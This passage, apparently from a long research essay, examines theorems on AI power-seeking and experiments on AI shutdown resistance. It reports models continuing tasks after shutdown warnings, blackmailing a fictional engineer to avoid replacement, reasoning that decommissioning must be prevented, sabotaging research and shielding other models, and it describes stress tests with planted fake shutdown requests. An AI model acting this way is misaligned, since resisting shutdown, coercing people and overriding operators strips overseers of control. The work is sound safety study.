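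Turner's most sweeping dismissal came on 5 March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers. The footnote goes further than the 2023 notice because it includes the 2022 paper. He did not explain there why that paper's counts are irrelevant. But the essay's main objection to counting arguments, taken from Belrose and Pope, is a doubt about premise 3, and that doubt applies to the 2022 results as much as to those of 2021.

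### What the theorems might still describe

In his note to Ngo, Turner added that the theorems have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", but not for optimal policies for a reward function. A planning ontology is the set of things and situations that a system represents when it compares plans.

Suppose designers train the robot with a reward for being in the library, and it learns to plan with a simple map of its own. On this map, the resting places are "off", "the room on the left" and "the room on the right". The robot gives each place a score and goes to the one with the highest score. Four of the six possible rankings would send it through the hall, as before. But the robot now acts on scores it learned, and the training reward matters only because it influenced them.

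This reading avoids premise 5 and answers part of Ngo's objection. A system that has thought of a dozen plans may well be able to pick the best of them by its own standards, even though no system could compute the best policy for the real world. The theorems could then apply to those dozen plans, if they have the symmetries the theorems require.

However, we would need evidence that the system plans in this way and scores outcomes consistently. Turner expressed a similar reservation in his post on the 2022 paper, saying the results are informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. A trained network may not be a decision-maker of this kind. In the 2023 discussion, he said he did not think the maze-solving network he had studied represents a reward function internally and optimizes it. Even if a system does plan toward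 outcomes, premise 3 would still need to be shown.

### Why Turner became less worried

In a footnote dated September 2024, Turner wrote that he no longer felt so "doomy" about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. He attached the footnote to an earlier remark in his post on the 2022 paper, where he had approved of the first paper's "more doomy tone" about AI risk. He already considered the optimal-policy setting misleading when he made that remark, which suggests that losing faith in his theorems was not enough to make him less worried.

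He gave broader reasons in his 2024 essay. He had come to think that many of the standard arguments for catastrophe were weak, most importantly the counting argument for scheming, and he undid the changes they had made to his beliefs. He also said that reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a well-known list of reasons to expect disaster, had made him more optimistic because so many of its arguments seemed to rest on vague analogies and intuitions about evolution. He pointed out that Bostrom had called reinforcement learning an unpromising route to safe AI, but it had since become one of the best tools for aligning AI systems.

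These reasons overlap with his doubts about the theorems. Both his own work and Bostrom's pessimism about reinforcement learning relied on the belief that trained systems seek reward, so giving up that belief weakened both. His doubts about the theorems therefore seem to have been part of a larger reassessment.

Turner limited his optimism to the claim that developers would probably not produce a schemer just by scaling up networks, pretraining them on text and applying a light round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He said he was not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy. One commenter agreed that a schemer was unlikely but put the chance closer to 5 percent than 0.1 percent, which would still be a serious risk.

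Turner explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time, with rewards for outcomes in rich environments, until they learn to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce it. He did not think it would obviously lead to disaster by default. Another critic noted that developers had already moved beyond the training method the essay describes by applying reinforcement learning to models' chains of reasoning. The essay's reassurance therefore covers less of current practice than its title suggests.

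Turner has continued to work on the problem, and as of April 2026 he was a research scientist on the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind. In the 2024 essay, he listed dangers that still worried him, including people turning AI models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, misuse by governments, and competitive pressure to hand economic decisions over to machines. He opposed laws that assume scheming is likely, but he still wanted researchers to test models for it. He also thought it reasonable to have rules that trigger specific countermeasures if anyone observes a system seeking power on its own.

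## A theorem about goals learned in training

If a trained system need not pursue its training reward, the theorems might still apply to whatever goal it has learned, as Turner suggested in his note to Ngo. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to prove such a result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that the training reward may not be the system's goal, and that training does not pick goals at random from all possible goals. Instead of premise 5, they assume that the system learns some goal for which its behavior in training was optimal.

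### Goals compatible with training

A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state the system visited in training, the action it learned to take is optimal for that reward function. In the coin game, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end in training.

Suppose designers train a robot in a building with two rooms, Desk and Bench. At each time step, the robot can stay where it is or cross to the other room. The designers reward each step it spends in Bench, and the robot learns to go there and stay. This behavior is optimal for every goal that values Bench at least as highly as Desk.

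After training, someone carries the robot to the lobby of a second building, which it could not have reached by itself and can't leave. From the lobby it can press an off switch, or it can enter a kitchen, an attic or a cellar and stay there. We can't infer from the robot's behavior in training how it values these places, because nothing it did could affect whether it reached them. We can therefore shuffle the values its goal assigns to them in any way, and the goal remains compatible with training.

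Suppose each goal assigns a value of 0 or 1 to every place except the lobby, which is left out because the robot never returns to it. Three of the four ways to assign values to the desk and the bench are compatible with training. Each of these can be combined with any of the 16 ways to assign values to the four new places, so 48 goals are compatible.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that shutdown ends the run, so the agent collects the value of the off state only once. At γ = 0.9, an off state worth 1 gives the robot a total of 0.9, while a room worth 1 gives 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. So the robot enters a room whenever at least one room is worth 1. The table covers the 16 ways to value the new places.

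| New places worth 1 | Goals | Favor shutdown | Favor a room | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by three gives 42 compatible goals for which the robot avoids shutdown, 3 for which it favors shutdown, and 3 ties. If training is equally likely to produce each of the 48 goals, the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 87.5 percent.

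### The general result

The proof uses the matching argument again, swapping the off state's value with that of each suitable room in turn. If there are *n* such rooms, then ignoring ties, at least *n* / (*n* + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. In the second row of the table, three goals avoid shutdown for every one that doesn't, which is exactly this minimum.

A room is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it and the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is above 1. If the robot can stay in a room *d* steps from the lobby, this number is γ^(*d* − 1) / (1 − γ). A room one step away qualifies at any γ above zero, but a room ten steps away qualifies only if γ is above about 0.82. More patient agents therefore have a larger *n*.

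The forecast depends on three large assumptions: that training gives the system a goal, that every compatible goal is equally likely, and that the system acts optimally for its goal in the new situation. The proof still assumes optimality, since it compares optimal policies for the learned goal, although *The Veto Variable* says the result moves the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training "rather than discharging it".

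Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that the robot gets a reward of −1 per step in every place. Shutdown is then best because it ends the penalty, and shuffling the rewards among the places doesn't change this because they are identical. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, describe an earlier model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has zero. The optimal agent in that model tries to shut down immediately.

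The size of the majority depends on how the model treats shutdown. In the 2021 theorems, the agent receives the off state's reward at every step, as it would in any other state where it stays. If we count the 48 goals that way, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under 21 of them, better by shutting down under 3, and equally well either way under 24.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to the states it saw in training. The proof also needs another condition they don't list, that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose a door that the robot never used leads from the desk to the lobby, and its goal values the bench at 1, the off state at 5 and everything else at 0. From the desk, the bench gives a total of 9 and the off switch only 4.05, so going to the bench is optimal. If we swap the values of the off state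 and the kitchen, going through the door to the kitchen gives 40.5. The robot's behavior in training is not optimal for this new goal, so the new goal is outside the compatible set.

This matters for a system that knows about the world beyond its training. Such a system may be able to influence whether people deploy it. If it can, its behavior in training depends partly on how it values what happens after training.

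### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Turner objected that trained networks don't behave as they would if training were equally likely to produce any compatible goal. In the maze experiments, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block in the top right corner during training. The compatible set places no limits on goals in new mazes, so it includes a goal that rewards only the bottom-left square. If the rewarded square were chosen at random in an open 15-by-15 maze, it would be in the top-right block only 11 percent of the time, but the real network often went there. Turner had predicted this from the simpler idea that networks develop motives tied to things that obviously correlated with past reward.

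Krakovna replied that the compatible set was meant to predict only that a network would tend to seek power, not where it would go in general. She thought power would also be useful for the kinds of motive that Turner described. That may well be true, but it is the informal argument for instrumental convergence. The figure of *n* / (*n* + 1) depends on assuming an even spread, and we can't use it as a probability without that assumption. Turner still expected systems that act as agents to show instrumental convergence, but he didn't think this result gave a valid argument for it.

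Thorstad (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake. You have never been in this situation, but you know that stealing is wrong, so you leave the snake alone. If every goal compatible with its training were equally likely, an agent that learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones. Thorstad argues that current systems do apply what they learn to new situations, though imperfectly, because they learn to represent features that many situations share.

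Shared features can change the count. Suppose the robot can distinguish only two kinds of place. The bench and the off state are one kind, perhaps because both are quiet, and the desk and the three rooms are the other. A goal then assigns only two values, and three combinations are compatible with training. One favors shutdown, one favors a room and one is a tie. If instead the kitchen resembles the bench and all the other new places resemble the desk, two goals favor a room, one is a tie and none favors shutdown. The map is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the system groups new situations with old ones.

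Thorstad accepts a related worry that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks. But he points out that the theorem does not support this worry, because it assumes the new situation is unlike training and does not show that real shutdown requests would be unlike training.

Training could also bias the learned goals toward power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect systems to learn goals that consistently accompany reward. Since many real tasks require resources, training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them, until the systems value resources for their own sake.

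*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a small error of this kind can make an agent perform very badly. The paper considers a reward function that a program learns from people's choices, which reflect both what people want and what they think will help them get it. In an example like the paper's, an agent passes through a workshop, where each step gives a reward of −1, to reach a prize worth 20. It then waits 100 steps on average before it can try again. Each cycle takes about 102 steps, so the agent earns roughly 0.19 per step. If the learned reward function mistakenly gives the workshop +1 instead of −1, repeating the cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step and staying in the workshop appears to earn 1. An agent that optimizes the learned function stays there forever and loses 1 per step. The theorem concerns errors in the reward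 function, so it doesn't show that networks learn goals with the same error.

### Does training produce a goal at all?

Ngo's objection to Turner, that networks may learn to follow rules more readily than to plan toward outcomes, also applies here. If the robot has learned only the rule "go to the bench and stay there", it need not rank the kitchen and the off state at all. In the lobby, it might go through whichever door looks most like the way to the bench, so we couldn't predict its choice by counting goals.

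One defender of the result answered that the network needn't store a reward function, as long as the system behaves as though it were maximizing one. But in the lobby, every available action, including pressing the switch, is optimal for some compatible goal. So describing the robot's behavior as optimal for a goal doesn't rule out any action in advance unless we also know which goals are likely.

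A better reply is that training on long tasks favors planning. A rule that works in a two-room building is easy to learn by repetition, but a task with 20 successive yes-or-no choices has over a million possible sequences. A system that can predict the results of its actions does not need to have practiced every sequence. Ngo and colleagues argue that planning makes efficient use of limited data, especially when early choices have effects much later. They therefore expect that, as developers build networks capable of planning, training will push systems to plan for outcomes the systems represent internally.

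Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that the ingredients of planning toward goals can appear in networks without anyone building them in. Some networks trained to make sequences of decisions showed signs of internal planning, in both their behavior and their internal workings, and handled harder problems than those in training. In a simple car-racing game, networks learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product of learning to drive. But Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks plan toward goals in this way.

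Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove part of the reply. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* steps to complete in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They show that anyone with access to the agent's policy could work out the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

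√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent's choice reveals which goal is more achievable. Agents that are competent only at goals for the very next step do not need to know these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and stochastic agents, and shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

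These results count against the idea that a system could succeed at a wide range of long tasks using only rules that contain no information about consequences. They don't show that the system has a goal of its own, because the agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal someone gives it. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which excludes permanent shutdown.

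### Later theorems on training and shutdown

Other work examines when training fails to determine which goal a policy learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study mazes in which the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, and training can end with any policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.002 of the best. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001, so training may produce it, even though it fails in most mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

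They propose letting a second program choose the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A policy that ignores the cheese then trains on many mazes where it gets less reward for doing so. They prove that ideal training of this kind rules out the wrong goal within the range of mazes available. In their experiments, existing methods based on the idea were more reliable than ordinary training but did not always succeed. The method can't help if every maze available before deployment has the cheese in the corner. Krakovna and Kramar assume this kind of gap between training and deployment.

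In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback based only on behavior can't guarantee that an AI system learns to report what it believes, even if every judgment in training is right. The system they consider answers questions about things its developers can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining at a remote weather station. It might instead learn to give the answer that the developers would judge correct. Like the maze theorem, this result shows that an unintended outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

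Gunter and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a system accepts shutdown in one setting and the setting then changes slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, nearly optimal policies will still shut down. If every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps.

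The exception is "playing dead", in which the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it may let an agent that used to shut down avoid shutdown forever.

A separate theorem covers systems like language models, whose policy is fixed and responds smoothly to small changes in the numerical representation of its input. It limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs move away from those used in testing. The theorem doesn't assume that the model has a goal or acts optimally, but it does require evidence, from observing the model, that it shuts down reliably in testing.

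## What the behaviour of trained systems shows

In 2021, Turner predicted that robots and other embodied agents of the time would not act to ensure their own survival, because their training could not reach situations in which an agent has much power. He expected this to change as training improved. He gave the example of Minecraft agents rewarded for ending up in one part of a huge map, with a different part chosen for each training run. A weak agent will wander near its starting point whatever the reward. Most destinations are far away, so a strong agent will usually begin by taming a horse and heading for the Nether, where each block traveled counts as eight in the ordinary world.

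Language models have resisted shutdown in several experiments. This supports the theorems only if the models resist because staying on helps them achieve a goal, as the theorems describe. A model might instead be imitating what people have written about AI, continuing a task out of habit, or misunderstanding its instructions. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change something that would affect the model's behaviour under one explanation but not the others.

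### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models request and solve math problems one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

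When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad notes that this is one study of one task, in which resisting did no significant harm. He also suggests that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with a clear instruction to comply, but not for the original runs, in which o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time.

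Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell which mattered more. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting as non-compliance any response to the warning other than an immediate request for the next problem.

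| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut the machine down | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it should allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting all the answers | 100% |

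The last two rows are evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake. The threat of being wiped made no difference, and the model did not resist after it had finished its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. The true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 percent where there were no cases in 1,000 runs, and about 0.6 percent where there were none in 500 (at 95 percent confidence).

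BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication using Palisade's code and standard. In 100 runs, o4-mini resisted shutdown about 15 percent of the time despite an instruction to allow it, and never resisted with DeepMind's clearer wording. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had not eliminated resistance, and DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its version.

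Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, not to survive. Commenters on DeepMind's article mainly disputed whether that counts as instrumental convergence. One critic thought it did, because the models had noticed that shutdown would get in the way of their goal. In the critic's view, a clear order merely outweighed this reason to avoid shutdown. A member of the DeepMind team distinguished a narrow form, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a general form, in which training has made a model preserve itself whatever it is doing. The team member argued that the narrow form and a tendency to follow instructions were enough to explain the results. The critic answered that the general form is only the narrow one repeated across many tasks.

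The critic is right about the original argument, since Omohundro's chess robot has no general wish to survive either. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models reasoned like the chess robot, because a simple habit of persisting would also disappear once the task was complete. Misunderstanding also played a part. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply with the original prompt, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With advance notice, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89 percent of those failures.

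Persistence also seems to explain much of what happens in more ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from real developers' sessions. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorized operator.

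In 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had rates of 0.3 percent or less in all three settings.

About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. Another 14 percent mentioned that the work was nearly finished, and 12 percent prioritised the task. Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because it had used 95 percent of its budget, and it treated the order as a reason to hurry. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious.

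That suspicion can be reasonable. In an earlier version of the tests, where agents could not check who had sent the request, Fable 5 failed to comply 23 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with zero in the main tests. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 unauthorized shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed real requests, wrongly stopped for 26 of them, while Qwen ignored all 32. A low rate of resistance may therefore partly reflect a readiness to obey anyone.

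Doubt about the sender does not explain every case. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses, or just under 1 percent of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Even in these cases, the model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior. The tests also cannot detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending the request. They cover only goals given in the model's instructions, not goals it may have acquired in training.

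### Imitating what people have written

Models have behaved much worse in experiments that put them under more pressure. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, the model read in a fictional company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, so these rates do not measure how often models would resort to blackmail in normal use.

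The models sometimes reasoned in writing from a goal to the means of achieving it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model was assigned the goal of serving American interests. The model wrote that it could not do this if it were decommissioned, and concluded that it had to prevent its decommissioning.

In one variation of the experiment, the replacement had the same goals as the model. Models blackmailed less often in this case, but some still did it, according to the news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. A model that cared only about its goal, and trusted the replacement to pursue it equally well, would have had no reason to resist being replaced. The drop in blackmail therefore suggests that means-end reasoning had some influence. The remaining cases suggest either distrust of the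 replacement or another cause.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the main cause was imitation. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, with no examples of Claude acting as an agent with tools. They argue that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on the texts it had learned from. Many of those texts were science fiction about misbehaving AI.

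In a related test reported by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name has no effect on which actions would achieve the goal, so means-end reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

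They found less support for the idea that reward caused the problem. Further reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's behaviour on the tests, but this training used tasks chosen to make the model harmless. Rewards for completing difficult tasks may still have contributed to the original problem.

Imitation can produce self-preserving behavior without reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers that argued against shutdown because it would leave work unfinished and lose accumulated context. A second AI system questioned the models in 36 new scenarios, and a third rated their responses for self-preservation on a scale of 1 to 10. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for keeping the model running, but no deception or refusal.

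In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown. This behavior is also hard to explain as a means to a model's own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, since people often protect others they empathize with. They also considered whether the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

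A model that imitates human writing can also reason about how to reach a goal, because many characters in that writing pursue goals. It might have learned to play a character who works out that shutdown would defeat its purpose and acts on that conclusion. The theorems could apply to such a character if changing its goal changed its choices, but not if it resisted shutdown whatever its goal was.

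*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's role affects its recommendation about replacing one AI system with another that scores better on benchmarks. The model answers once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The benchmark scores are the same both times, so if the recommendation changes, the role must be the cause. But the test doesn't show whether the model favors its own side as a means to a goal or because characters in stories usually do.

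### Whether reinforcement learning increases the behavior

The 2022 theorems concern how a training process responds to its reward, so it matters whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Yufei He and colleagues examined this in 2025 with InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks covering shutdown evasion, self-replication, hacking, hiding unwanted behavior, deception, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Comparing models trained in different ways can mislead because they usually differ in other respects too.

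*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* avoids part of this problem by applying the benchmark to successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B. After training on sample answers, the model gave responses that counted as instrumental on 25 percent of the tasks. The rate rose to 38 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then to 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, before falling to 12 percent by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the rate fell from 36 percent before these later stages to 22 percent after them.

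More than half of the rise came before this reinforcement learning began, and the later fall shows that more reinforcement learning does not always mean more instrumental behavior. But the training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems, and surviving longer or gaining resources does not help a model solve those. The theorems therefore give no clear reason to expect this training to produce power-seeking.

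The measurements are also rough. A model scored each response, and a second model agreed with it only 69 percent of the time on average, and 55 percent at the peak. The responses were only text. Some prompts invited the behavior being measured, such as one that asked for the model's plans for dealing with climate change skeptics at a conference, including any steps people might not immediately notice.

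### How to test the theorems directly

Most of these experiments start with trained models and change their instructions, the name in the story, or the consequences of shutdown. None compares the models that training produces when the rewards are shuffled.

A direct test could use a small environment with ten places where an agent can stay, one of which is an off state. Researchers would write ten reward functions, each rewarding a different place, and train 100 policies on each, starting from the same network but using different random choices in each run. If every policy learned to reach its rewarded place and stay there, 900 of the 1,000 would stay on.

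The detailed results would also show whether Turner's training condition holds. Repeating the experiment with better and worse learning algorithms would test Turner's prediction that the tendency grows as training can reach more distant outcomes.

A second map could help distinguish the theorems' explanation from imitation. Its door marked "shutdown" leads to nine resting places, and its other door leads to one. If policies choose doors because of the rewards behind them, most of the shuffled rewards should produce policies that choose the "shutdown" door. A language model that had learned from stories to avoid shutdown might still take the other door.

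On such a small map, a simple algorithm that explored everything would behave as the theorems predict, so we would learn little from it. The same result would be more informative for a large pretrained model, especially if researchers then placed the trained policies in a new environment with a new off switch to see whether their learned goals still favoured staying on.

Researchers could also run a test that takes less compute by shuffling the goals in a model's instructions, since the parameter in the 2022 theorems need not be a training reward. Some of those goals should be best achieved by shutting down. A model that treated shutdown only as a means to an end would switch itself off when given those goals and avoid doing so for many others. This would test how a trained model makes choices, but it would not show how a model trained on a different reward would behave.

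Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains policies on shuffled rewards and counts how many keep their options open, even in a small environment. The closest work is Turner's calculation for candy, chocolate and a hug, and Turner and Tadepalli's argument about *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Two readings of the mild behavior

Some people take the behavior of current models as evidence against the old argument that AI systems will seek power. These models can write complex software and easily explain why shutdown would prevent them from finishing a task, yet they nearly always stop when a properly identified operator tells them to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the usual case for power-seeking assumes an AI system that pursues only one narrow goal, and that real models have turned out to be much more complex psychologically.

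A defender of Amodei's view gave the example of a programming agent, which might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of completing its program. But training has shaped the agent to do the kinds of things that produce good code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. It could therefore accept the argument for taking over and still not act on it.

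Others reply that the argument was always about much more capable systems. One critic of Amodei thought it was no coincidence that current models are neither very powerful nor strongly inclined to seek power. In this critic's view, a system that never seeks power will either be unable to do the hardest things people want from AI or lose to a rival that does. Current models also have little to gain by resisting a shutdown request in the middle of a programming task.

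This reply is consistent with the theorems, but people could repeat it forever unless someone specifies how capable a system must be before the behaviour should appear. Turner's Minecraft example is more useful because it predicts a trend that researchers could measure, though the evidence so far doesn't show a clear trend. Palisade found the most resistance in the three most capable models it tested, but the two models that complied most reliably in Biyani and colleagues' main tests were among the most advanced.

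Low rates are also hard to interpret because developers train models not to behave this way. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its own blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader safety training, scored zero on the same test. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the ones it was trained on.
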